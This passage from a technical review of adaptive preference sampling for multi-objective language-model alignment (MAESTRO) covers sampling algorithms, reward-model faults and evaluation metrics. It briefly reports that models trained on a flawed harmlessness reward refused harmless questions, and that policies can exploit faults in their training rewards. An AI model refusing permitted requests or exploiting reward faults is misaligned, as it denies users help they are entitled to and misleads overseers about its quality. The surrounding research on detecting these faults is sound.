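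The second method trains the m reference models alongside the shared one. At every step, it draws an example from each distribution and compares the shared model's loss on it with the reference model's. Early comparisons are inaccurate because the references are still poor, but the error shrinks as they improve. For convex losses, the gap to the best solution falls in proportion to about √(log m/t) after t steps, which is nearly the best possible rate. The developer can stop at any time but must train m extra models. For eleven preferences and a 7-billion-parameter model, training these would remove most of the saving from using a single conditioned policy.

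### Choosing preferences by potential improvement

A developer can reduce the number of reference runs by choosing their preferences carefully. Optimistic linear support, an algorithm from multi-objective reinforcement learning, builds a set of separate policies as follows:

1. Train a policy for each vertex.
2. Find the corner weights, the preferences at which the best policy in the set changes.
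3. For each corner weight, calculate an upper bound on V\*(w) and subtract the best return in the set.
4. Train a policy at the corner weight with the largest difference, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

Only corner weights need to be checked, because the set's largest shortfall over the whole simplex provably occurs at one of them. The upper bound on the return relies on the fact that no outcome can beat an optimal policy at the preference for which that policy is optimal. On the quarter circle, the two vertex policies show that neither objective can exceed 1. The upper bound at (0.5, 0.5) is therefore 1, while the best policy so far returns 0.5. A linear program finds such bounds for any number of policies.

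The figures below continue the example. They hold if every run finds the best policy for its preference and takes 9.3 GPU hours, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

| Policies trained | Bound on the largest shortfall | Actual largest shortfall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.207 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.058 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 46 |

Three well-chosen references would thus locate V\*(w) to within 0.121 at every w, with about a quarter of the training that eleven would need. The developer could then use the best reference return at each w as an estimate of V\*(w) when training a conditioned model. A front with sharp bends might need more references, and noise in training would loosen the bounds.

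*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) extended this algorithm and compared it with Worst Case Policy Iteration, which always trains a new policy at the preference where the existing set has the lowest return. It stops when that lowest return no longer rises. On the quarter circle, it would stop once it had a policy for the centre, because no policy can return more than 0.707 there.

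The same thing happened in their experiments. In one task, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Under the lowest-return rule, the agent learned no new policies after it had solved the preference with the lowest attainable value, so its average return over 64 test preferences stayed below the best possible. Optimistic linear support and random preference selection both continued to improve.

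The lowest-return rule did better early on. In a second task, its policies led for the first five iterations before progress stopped. In a third, with a simulated robot arm, it covered a larger area of outcomes for the first six. Low return was therefore a useful guide at first, when it often coincided with a lack of training, but became misleading later. These experiments trained separate policies, and adding no policy has a harsher effect than only sampling some preferences less often, as an adversary does. Still, they suggest that a developer using return should watch the later part of training most closely.

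Optimistic bounds are reliable only if each policy in the set is close to optimal. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an algorithm called GPI-LS. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) combines existing policies by taking, in each situation, the action with the highest estimated value for w under any of them. If the estimates are accurate, the combination is at least as good as every policy in the set. GPI-LS calculates how much the combination improves on the best single policy at each corner weight, and trains next at the weight where that improvement is largest. The existing policies can already achieve the gain this score measures, whereas an optimistic bound may be unattainable.

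A test of GPI-LS on Deep Sea Treasure allowed only 4,000 training steps per iteration, too few for every policy to become optimal. Optimistic linear support added poor policies to its set, chose the wrong preferences to train on next, and converged to an incomplete solution. GPI-LS quickly reduced the largest shortfall to nearly zero. Training on random preferences gave variable results and worse final performance.

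GPI needs an estimated value for every action, which PPO does not provide. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) adapts GPI-LS to a single conditioned PPO policy for simulated trucks, with rewards for safety, energy cost and driver cost. It estimates the attainable value by running a combined policy that takes whichever action has the highest probability under any preference learned so far. This is a heuristic, because a policy can assign high probability to a bad action.

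Each episode in their method uses either the newly selected preference or one from an earlier set, with equal probability, so the policy keeps training on what it has already learned. In medium traffic, the method found more collision-free policies and a wider range of trade-offs than GPI-LS with a deep Q-network. Both versions chose preferences by potential improvement, so the comparison is better evidence about the learning algorithm than about the score.

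A developer could apply a simpler version of the idea to a conditioned language model, without training references, by generating responses under every prefix on a grid and scoring them all with every set of weights. Suppose the prefix (0.8, 0.2) gives average rewards of (0.90, 0.30), and the prefix (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.95, 0.25). Under the weights (0.8, 0.2), the first prefix scores 0.78 and the second scores 0.81, so the model could do at least 0.03 better at those weights. Eleven prefixes require only eleven sets of responses for all 121 comparisons. The test misses improvements that the model cannot yet achieve under any prefix, and it shows no shortfall for a constant policy.

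### Sampling where the model already succeeds

Adaptive sampling can also favour preferences that already give good results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning*, use this approach for Pareto fronts with gaps. In their experiments, a preference sets the direction in which to search for a solution, and some directions may contain no Pareto-optimal solution, so training on them wastes effort. With a weighted sum, however, every preference has a best attainable return, so there is less reason to skip any.

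After each pass through the data, their method ranks the sampled preferences by how many other solutions dominate the solution each preference produced, breaking ties in favour of solutions far from their neighbours. It then fits a mixture of Dirichlet distributions to the highest-ranked preferences and samples the next pass from that mixture. Unlike MAESTRO's single Dirichlet distribution, the mixture can have several peaks inside the simplex.

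The method had the best average rank among five methods on five synthetic problems, at 2.0 for hypervolume (the size of the region that the solutions dominate) and 1.8 for distance from the true front. However, it had the lowest hypervolume of the five on one problem, DTLZ5. It had the highest hypervolume on three image-classification tasks. On Multi-Fashion, for example, it scored 2.40, and the next best method scored 2.32.

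The method succeeded on Multi-Fashion, but because good solutions clustered in the middle of the front, it sampled mostly middle preferences and produced mostly middle solutions. When Ye and colleagues kept a larger share of the preferences on another image task, they saw a similar pattern, with solutions that were closer to the front but less diverse. Under this rule, a preference that gives poor results because it had too little training may get even less in the next pass.

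An adversary could also use the mixture, fitted to the preferences with the largest shortfalls, to cover two separate hard regions at once. The developer would need to choose the number of components carefully. On a problem whose front has four separate parts, Ye and colleagues found that four components roughly matched the parts, one component covered a single area, and eight produced only three peaks, perhaps because the mixture had too many parameters to fit.

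## Detecting and limiting over-weighting of hard regions

An adversary that finds a hard region can sample it too often, leaving the policy with little training on other preferences. The adversary may not correct this, because it measures payoffs only at the preferences it samples. Errors in the reward models can also steer it toward the wrong region.

### Neglected preferences

One pass through BeaverTails uses 30,000 training prompts, each with its own preference. The table shows where those preferences would fall if α stayed constant, and how often the 8 draws that update the adversary would include an extreme preference.

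| α | Prompts with w₁ above 0.9 | Prompts with w₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 | Adversary batches with either weight above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 12,200 | 1,100 | nearly all |
| (1, 1) | 3,000 | 6,000 | 83% |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 460 | 10,000 | 22% |
| (5, 5) | 27 | 14,000 | 1.4% |

Moving α from (1, 1) to (5, 5) cuts practice at weights above 0.9 by a factor of about 110, while moving it to (0.1, 0.1) cuts practice at balanced weights by a factor of only about 5. High weights also become rarer as the number of objectives grows. With three objectives, even uniform sampling gives about 300 prompts with w₁ above 0.9, and α = (5, 5, 5) gives practically none.

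The average training reward is a poor indicator of this failure because it changes with the sampled preferences. On the payoff curve from the worked example, moving from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) lowers the average payoff from 0.57 to 0.50 even if the model stays the same. A falling return at the neglected preferences, measured on a fixed grid, is a more reliable sign.

### Blind spots

Once the adversary has concentrated on central preferences, it is unlikely to detect that performance at the extremes has worsened. If α stayed at (5, 5) for all 470 iterations of a BeaverTails run, the adversary would draw about 7 extreme preferences in total.

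Those few draws would barely move it. Suppose one draw has w₁ = 0.95 and a payoff 0.3 below the batch average. At η = 0.1, that draw lowers α₂ by about 0.8% and raises α₁ by about 0.3%. If both ends of the simplex have decayed and the 7 draws split evenly between them, together they lower each parameter by about 2% over the whole run, whereas returning from 5 to 1 would take an 80% cut.

Damage is easier to catch if it spreads from extreme preferences toward balanced ones. At (5, 5), 27% of the adversary's batches include a preference with one weight above 0.8. The 64 responses that train the policy also have rewards, which a developer can inspect without extra work. But only 11% of these 64-response batches would include a weight above 0.9, so the developer has to request extreme preferences deliberately to check them reliably.

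### Where MAESTRO's adversary went

These calculations make one of MAESTRO's results puzzling. Lee and colleagues write that their adversary concentrates on interior trade-offs, where the objectives conflict. On HH-RLHF, fixed sampling at (5, 5) collapsed the front for humor and helpfulness, so an adversary that moved to the centre should have risked the same collapse. Yet MAESTRO produced a good front.

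They infer this from the trained model's low returns near the centre on BeaverTails. But during training the adversary acts on smoothed ranks, which remove each objective's overall level, and the collapse occurred on a different dataset. The paper gives the starting value of α but no later values in its text, tables or captions, so it does not establish which preference weights the adversary concentrated on.

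One possible explanation is that α moved slowly from its uniform start. On the worked example's payoff curve, both parameters reach about 2.5 by the end of a BeaverTails run. Because early sampling is close to uniform, the full run still includes about 1,250 prompts with w₁ above 0.9, compared with 27 under fixed (5, 5).

This explanation is less convincing for HH-RLHF, where a pass takes about 2,500 iterations. If α followed the same curve, it would end near (6, 6), more concentrated than the setting that collapsed. The run would still include about 1,650 prompts with w₁ above 0.9, compared with about 140 under fixed (5, 5). But three quarters of them would come in the first 470 iterations, and only about 25 in the last 700. The model would have to learn the extremes early and retain them with almost no further training on them.

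Alternatively, payoffs for humor and helpfulness may have been lowest near the vertices, in which case the adversary would have lowered α below 1. That would fit the finding that fixed (0.5, 0.5) recovered the front for this pair, but it would contradict the claim about interior trade-offs. The adversary could also have favoured one objective, for example with α = (2, 4), which none of the three fixed settings does.

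It is less likely that α hardly moved, because MAESTRO would then have resembled fixed uniform sampling, and Lee and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two on this pair. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of that gap.

If developers log the adversary's sampling distribution, α, during training, they can test whether the adversary needs to respond to the model. They could train a second model on the recorded sequence of α values with the adversary switched off. If it does as well as the first, adapting to the second model was unnecessary, and a preset schedule would be enough. A third run could draw from all the recorded distributions in random order to test whether the change over time matters.

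### Two hard regions and one peak

A single Dirichlet distribution fits two separate hard regions inside the simplex poorly. Suppose the regions are the bands where w₁ is between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8. Uniform sampling puts 20% of its draws in the two bands, and the best symmetric Dirichlet distribution puts 22% there. The adversary can do much better by targeting only one band. With α = (25, 75), about three quarters of the draws fall in the lower band and almost none in the upper one.

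The adversary may therefore settle on one band and neglect the other, or alternate between them. If it alternates, the logged mean weight would swing back and forth while the total of α stays high. The cycling between policy and adversary described earlier could produce the same pattern, so the developer should also check whether the grid shows low returns in two separate places.

An equal mixture of Dir(25, 75) and Dir(75, 25) would put about three quarters of the draws in the two bands combined. Ye and colleagues found that fitting such mixtures during training added little time. On Multi-Fashion, their method took 214 seconds, compared with 194 for COSMOS, which samples from a fixed Dirichlet distribution. Their network had only about 4,400 parameters. For a language model, fitting the mixture should take little compute, but generating enough responses to locate each hard region could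 take a lot.

### Errors in the reward models

A region can also look hard or easy because a reward model is wrong. Lee and colleagues found such a fault in the harmlessness reward model they used on HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the trained models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalized them.

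The fault affected every method in their comparison. When they rescored the responses with the second set of reward models, the half of every front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives. They did not see this on BeaverTails, where the questions really are harmful and refusing is usually right.

This fault inflates the return at high harmlessness weights, so an adversary is unlikely to sample them more often. If it did, the extra training would only reinforce needless refusals. The opposite fault, low scores for good responses, would lead the adversary to add training that cannot fix the problem. Using shortfall as the score does not help in either case, because the estimate of V\*(w) comes from the same reward model.

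Reward models are especially unreliable when they have little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) studied this problem in MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group of annotators. The error bound for a group's reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the bound is about ten times as large as for a model fitted to everyone's data.

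Such noise can mislead a worst-case method. Suppose the policy serves two groups equally well, but the estimate for the smaller group has a standard error of 0.2 and the estimate for the larger group is exact. The smaller group will appear worse off half the time, by 0.16 on average, and better off the rest of the time. Even when the method picks the right group, it trains the policy on an inaccurate estimate of that group's preferences.

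To fix this, Mukherjee and colleagues train one layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and add a small output for each group. They tested it on film reviews, where the minority wanted positive, concise text, and on maths problems, where the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score under each approach.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared layer |
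|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the true rewards gave 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. The shared layer helped on reviews whatever the minority's share of the data, but on maths the separate models did better once that share reached 15%. The maths scores for separate models are erratic, with a better result at 1% than at 5%, so small differences in those columns mean little.

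In preference sampling, the corresponding risk arises when an objective's reward model has learned from few comparisons. The model's errors then affect every preference that gives this objective a large weight. Before using an adversary, a developer should measure how accurately each reward model predicts held-out human choices.

### When extra weight changes little

Giving a hard group more weight does not always improve results on new examples, even when the rewards are accurate. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* tested group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gradually raises the weight of groups with a high training loss. One task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with blond men in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. A second task, MultiNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it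 or does neither.

| Task and training | Worst-group test accuracy, plain averaging | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, trained to convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard length | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the longer training, both methods fitted almost every training example. No group then had a high training loss, so changing the group weights had almost no effect. Stopping early left some training errors, which group DRO could shift away from the worst group. A strong penalty on the size of the parameters had a similar effect on the hair-colour task, but not on MultiNLI. On a third task, with photographs of birds, group DRO helped even without these measures, raising worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

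The same experiments show that giving small groups too much weight can reduce accuracy on others. Sampling every group equally often on MultiNLI gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% from plain averaging. The model fitted the rare group extremely well at the expense of others. On the bird photographs, a moderate bonus for small groups raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but doubling that bonus improved accuracy on the small groups while lowering it on the larger ones.

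Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why the weights can stop affecting the result of training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, minimizes the unweighted average loss over the training examples.) Their simplest proof concerns a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the amounts in that combination, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one model reachable in this way fits every example. If training drives the error to zero, it ends at that model whatever the weights were.

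Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits. Plain averaging, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. A weak penalty on parameter size made no difference, but a strong one kept the models from fitting the data and led the three methods to different parameters. They also proved similar results for very wide neural networks.

Most of the conditions in these proofs do not hold for MAESTRO.

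| Condition in the proofs | MAESTRO |
|---|---|
| The same labelled examples recur throughout training | Each prompt appears in one batch, with newly written responses |
| Training error approaches zero | The reward has no target value to fit, and the KL penalty holds the policy back |
| Training continues for a very long time | One pass through the prompts |
| The network is linear or extremely wide | Low-rank adapters on a 7-billion-parameter transformer |
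| Every example keeps some weight | Every region keeps some probability, though it can be tiny |

The proofs therefore don't imply that MAESTRO will fail. They are more relevant to methods that reweight a fixed set of human comparisons, such as Ramesh and colleagues' version of DPO, if training continues until the model fits nearly all the comparisons. A developer who makes many passes over a small set of prompts should also watch for memorization and keep the evaluation-grid prompts out of training.

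The sampling distribution stops mattering once a model serves every preference as well as possible, so the advantage of MAESTRO's adversary over fixed uniform sampling may shrink as training gets longer. Comparing the two methods after several training passes would test this.

### Reserving part of the sampling

The most direct way to keep the policy from neglecting rarely sampled preferences is to draw a fixed share of the training preferences from a distribution that the adversary cannot change. If 20% of the draws are uniform and the rest come from Dir(5, 5), a BeaverTails run includes about 620 prompts with w₁ above 0.9, compared with 27 under Dir(5, 5) alone. By the lemma on rare regions, the policy can then lose about 23 points at the extremes for each point it gains elsewhere without lowering its average. Without the uniform draws, it could lose more than 500.

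The adversary's 8 draws should still come from Dir(α), because its gradient formula assumes this. Including the uniform draws would require a correction that almost cancels them. At w₁ = 0.95, for example, it multiplies a draw's influence by about 0.016. A uniform share therefore keeps training the policy on weights the adversary rarely samples, but the adversary still gets little information about them.

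*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) uses a fixed mixture of preferences without an adversary. It trains a controller for a hybrid truck with six costs, including fuel, battery wear and emissions. Three quarters of the preferences are drawn from a uniform distribution, and the rest weight all six costs equally. The equal weights are added because uniform sampling rarely produces balanced preferences with six objectives. Only about 2.5% of uniform draws keep every weight at or below 0.25.

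It is unclear how much the mixture helped. Rownak and colleagues retrained the controller once for each change to the concentration or the equal-weight share. The truck must finish each trip with its battery close to a set charge, and none of the changes affected whether the controller met this requirement on every route at equal weights. The researchers do not report the effect at other preferences, where a change in sampling might matter more.

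Their results make a stronger case for testing on a fixed grid. They also trained a PPO-based controller and tested it at 32 preferences, without the random variation in actions used during training. On one training route, the controller had met the battery requirement on more than 99.7% of training trips, but in two of its ten runs it missed the requirement at 26 and 30 of the 32 test preferences. The change from random to fixed actions caused these failures, not the preference sampling, but they were not visible in the training figures. A grid test of a language model should likewise use the generation settings that users will have.

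### A procedure for monitoring and correction

Researchers have used some of the steps below, and the rest follow only from the calculations above. The suggested values are for two objectives and a training run as long as the one on BeaverTails.

| Step | Suggested setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log α and count the draws in each tenth of the range of w₁ | Every iteration | Reasoned |
| Measure returns on a fixed grid | 11 preferences, 100 held-out prompts, five times per run | Used by Lee and colleagues after training; Rownak and colleagues also checked one preference every 20 updates |
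| Rescore the grid responses with other reward models and read a sample | At each grid test | Tested: it exposed the HH-RLHF fault |
| Reserve a uniform share of the policy's draws | 20% | Used with fixed sampling; untested with an adversary |
| Narrow the limits on α | 0.5 to 2 | Reasoned |
| Lower the adversary's step size, η | 0.03 instead of 0.1 | Gradual updates were more stable than jumps in group DRO; η itself is untested |
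| Stop the adversary when the largest shortfall stops falling | After two grid tests without improvement | Reasoned |

The grid tests are practical to run. Each one needs 1,100 responses, so five need 5,500, about 16% of the roughly 34,000 responses that MAESTRO generates during training. If rewards vary between responses with a standard deviation of 1, each average of 100 responses has a standard error of 0.1, so a change of less than about 0.3 between two tests could be due to chance. Using the same prompts each time should make smaller changes detectable.

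The developer should check the reward models before changing the sampling. If the training reward model and a second one disagree about a region, more training there could make the model worse. If they agree, the developer can use the log and the grid together to decide what to change. If the total of α is rising and returns at the extremes are falling, the uniform share is probably too small or η too large. The developer should also raise the uniform share or lower η if both parameters have fallen well below 1 and balanced responses are getting worse. If returns dip in two separate places on the grid, the developer should use a mixture or a separate probability for each grid point.

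Lowering α_max is enough to protect against too much concentration on the centre. With a limit of 2, at least 5.6% of the draws from any symmetric distribution have a weight above 0.9. But the adversary could still choose α = (2, 0.001) and sample almost nothing except the first objective, so the lower limit has to rise too. With limits of 0.5 and 2, even the most lopsided distribution gives about 120 prompts in 30,000 with less than 0.1 of the weight on the favoured objective. The adversary is then much less able to focus on a narrow hard region, which may remove some of the benefit of using an adversary.

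A smaller η keeps more of that ability but delays its use. On the payoff curve from the worked example, η = 0.03 leaves both parameters near 1.5 at the end of a BeaverTails run, and about 10% of draws still have a weight above 0.9, compared with 3% at η = 0.1. On a longer dataset, the developer would need to lower η further to get the same result.

The stopping rule deals with regions where the return is low but cannot rise. It requires an estimate of the shortfall, either from a few reference models or from the test that compares the model's responses under different prefixes, which takes less compute. Once the largest shortfall has levelled off, concentrating sampling further reduces training on other preferences for no visible gain. The developer should then return to uniform sampling, or to the distribution of real requests if it is known, for the rest of the run, because freezing α would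 keep the concentrated distribution.

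## Judging whether it worked

A trained model gives a different result at each preference, so comparing two models means reducing a grid of results to a few numbers. Lee and colleagues use four metrics for this. Each can be misleading, and none measures how close a model comes to the best attainable return.

### Metrics for a grid of preferences

To evaluate a model, the developer requests each preference on a grid, generates responses to the same test prompts every time, and averages each reward. With two objectives, every preference gives one point on a plot of the two rewards. Five metrics summarize these points:

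| Metric | Definition | Better if | Name in the MAESTRO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | the area between a reference point and the model's outcomes (a volume for three objectives) | higher | HV |
| Mean scalarized return | the average of J_w over the grid | higher | inner product |
| Lowest return | the smallest J_w on the grid | higher | minimum scalarized return |
| Best-to-worst gap | the largest J_w minus the smallest | lower | preference gap |
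| Largest shortfall | the largest V\*(w) − J_w on the grid | lower | not reported |

The largest shortfall has an older name in decision support, maximum regret. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes it for a single outcome as the worst loss of utility over a set of possible weights. A conditioned policy has a different outcome for each w, so its loss has to be measured at each w.

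The quarter-circle front, where V\*(w) = √(w₁² + w₂²), shows how the metrics behave. The steerable policy reaches V\*(w) for every w, and the constant policy always returns (0.707, 0.707). A third policy swaps the two weights, so a user who asks for (0.8, 0.2) gets the best outcome for (0.2, 0.8). The figures below use 11 preferences and a reference point of (0, 0).

| Policy | Hypervolume | Mean return | Lowest return | Gap | Largest shortfall |
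|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Swapped | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Hypervolume is the same for the steerable and swapped policies because it does not depend on which preference produced which outcome. The lowest return does not distinguish the steerable policy from the constant one. The gap is smallest for the constant policy, even though that policy does not respond to the preference w. Lee and colleagues warn about this problem with the gap and interpret it together with the lowest return and the front.

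The mean return ranks the three policies sensibly, but a policy with a high mean can still do badly on a particular preference. When Lee and colleagues tested five methods on TL;DR, Panacea had the highest mean return, 0.670, but also the lowest worst-case return, −0.618.

Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Karouzos and Aletras set it at −9 on each objective and divide each score's distance above it by 18. At equal weights, their 9-billion-parameter LambdaMix model scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness. That one outcome covers an area of 0.787, or 90% of the model's hypervolume of 0.874. The version trained only at (0.5, 0.5), which barely responds to its weights, still reached a hypervolume of 0.820. A model that received the weights in its prompt reached 0.776.

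Lee and colleagues set the hypervolume reference point just below the lowest average reward among the compared methods on each objective. This makes hypervolume more sensitive to the spread of outcomes. But adding one weak method can move the reference point and change every score, so hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but it affects some metrics. Adding a constant to one reward can change which method has the highest minimum return or the smallest gap. It does not change any shortfall or the differences between methods in mean return, nor does it change hypervolume if the reference point moves with the rewards.

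Calculating the largest shortfall requires an estimate of V\*(w), and an undertrained reference model makes the shortfall look too small. Noise tends to make the largest shortfall look too big. If the true shortfall were zero at all 11 preferences and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.1, the largest of the 11 estimates would still average about 0.16. To avoid this bias, the developer can find the worst preference with half the test prompts and measure its shortfall with the other half.

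A grid can also miss failures between its points. Wang's theoretical guarantee covers every preference at once, but a grid with steps of 0.1 tests only 11. Testing a few randomly chosen preferences, such as (0.45, 0.55), would help check for these failures.

### Measuring whether a model follows its weights

Several papers from 2026 measure controllability, which is how reliably a change in the requested weights changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. For each objective, De las Heras Molins and colleagues calculate the Spearman correlation between its weight and its reward. On the quarter circle, both correlations are 1 for the steerable policy and −1 for the swapped one. They are undefined for the constant policy because its rewards never change.

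The researchers compared a conditioned PPO agent with two agents that received no weights, using three video games. In a multiplayer battle game, ordinary PPO had a hypervolume of 1.33 and the conditioned agent 0.37, although only the conditioned agent could respond to a request. Expected utility also failed to identify the controllable agent consistently. It is calculated using the best outcome for each user in the model's whole set, so the swapped policy on the quarter circle would score as well as the steerable one.

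The correlations revealed failures on individual objectives. In Snake, the conditioned agent's correlation between weight and reward was 0.96 for one objective and −0.66 for another, so raising the weight on the second objective tended to lower its reward. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design.

Rank correlation ignores the size of a change, so a model whose harmlessness score rises by only 0.001 at each step gets a perfect 1. Karouzos and Aletras therefore report the span of each objective, the difference between its highest and lowest average score on the grid. They also count reversals, where an objective's score falls as its weight rises.

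A wide span is not always useful. On maths problems with formatting instructions, a competing method that routes between adapters had an accuracy span of 0.77 with a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.48 for LambdaMix. The extra range was at lower accuracies, and the competing method had a smaller hypervolume, 0.823 against 0.890 for LambdaMix.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, add a measure of unintended effects. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with five adjustable qualities, such as energy use and arm swing. As one weight rises, they measure the average slope of its own reward. They also measure the average absolute slope of the other four rewards, which they call leakage.

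Their results show that a method can do better on coverage but worse on precision. In one simulator, combining the rewards before computing advantages gave a higher hypervolume than combining the advantages afterwards, as MAESTRO does (0.316 against 0.109), but also more leakage (0.285 against 0.108). In a second simulator, combining the advantages gave both higher hypervolume and lower leakage.

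These slopes have two limits for language models. With evenly spaced weights, the average slope depends only on the scores at the two ends, so a model that jumps from refusing to answering in full gets the same slope as one that changes gradually. With two objectives, raising one weight necessarily lowers the other, so the other reward is supposed to change. Leakage is therefore more informative with three or more objectives.

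*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently. Its method, MOC, trains the model to bring its average reward vector numerically close to the preference vector while also raising the weighted reward. This suits a user who wants rewards in a given proportion. But closeness depends on the reward scales, and on its own it can favour a worse outcome. In the quarter-circle example, (0.5, 0.5) exactly matches equal weights, although (0.707, 0.707) is better on both objectives.

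A model that maximizes a weighted sum perfectly can also fail this test. If the Pareto front is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the best outcome under weights of (0.6, 0.4) is (1, 0), so someone who requests 60% harmlessness should know whether the 60% is a weight or a target.

### MAESTRO's results

Lee and colleagues worked at a small scale, with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, short responses and small reward models. They used separate scorers based on GPT-2 large for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a classifier that favours brief, casual replies for humor. They evaluated with 11 preferences for two objectives and 13 for three, and the results in their tables are averages over five training seeds.

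These are the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. The last column is the lowest return plus the gap, which is each method's average return at the preference where the method does best.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean return | Lowest return | Gap | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.921 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.003 | 2.410 |
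| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.032 | 2.325 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.245 | 1.560 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.162 | 2.186 |

MAESTRO's lead in lowest return is large compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.029 for MAESTRO and 0.018 for Bone Soups. But MAESTRO's highest return is 0.49 lower than Bone Soups', so the gap between its highest and lowest returns is smaller partly because it performs worse on its best preference.

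Humor and helpfulness show the same pattern. MAESTRO's lowest return was 1.084, compared with 0.665 for Bone Soups, and its highest was 2.19, compared with 2.49. MAESTRO's returns are highest at the vertices on the first pair, so users who care about only one objective may be better off with Bone Soups. Either an adversary that favours balanced preferences or sharing one model among all preferences would produce this pattern.

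On TL;DR, the four reported metrics each favour a different method:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean return | Lowest return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **1.478** | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | **−0.184** | 2.256 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | **0.670** | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| RiC | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | **1.324** |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |

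MAESTRO and Bone Soups are effectively tied on hypervolume, with standard deviations of 0.111 and 0.026. MAESTRO came fourth of five on lowest return, the measure closest to what the adversary is meant to improve.

Lee and colleagues show the fronts for HH-RLHF and for three objectives but don't give these scores for them. MAESTRO had the outermost front on both HH-RLHF pairs. With three objectives on BeaverTails, it covered a wider region than the two soup methods and RiC.

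The tables omit MORLHF, so they cannot show the largest shortfall. In the plots, MAESTRO's fronts match or exceed MORLHF's. Wherever MAESTRO is ahead, MORLHF's return is below the attainable value and would be a poor estimate of V\*(w). A better estimate is the highest return at w that any available model achieves under any prefix.

When comparing MAESTRO with Bone Soups, Lee and colleagues left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on data that overlaps with the training set. This makes the comparison cleaner but may understate what Bone Soups can do. However, MAESTRO had the better front at all three learning rates they tried for both methods.

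### Tests on other rewards and objectives

A model can score well by exploiting faults in the reward models used to train it. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness responses with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets, while RiC's fell well inside the fronts of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. BeaverTails is the cleaner test because HH-RLHF's harmlessness reward gives higher scores to needless refusals.

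MAESTRO's evaluation relies entirely on reward models. Gupta and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of each competing method. They showed it each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed. A method won a prompt only if its response was better on one objective and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the other methods'. The same procedure would test whether MAESTRO's higher scores correspond to better answers.

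Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to follow weights in general. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed its prefix to request humor and helpfulness, and generated responses without further training. They did the reverse with a policy trained on humor and helpfulness. The transferred policies covered most of a front, with a range four to five times as wide as the base model's under the same prompts.

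The two pairs share helpfulness, so only one objective was new in each test, and the prefix described that objective in words. Transfer to two new objectives would be harder. The test also included no fixed-sampling model for comparison, so the result cannot show whether the adversary made the skill more general.

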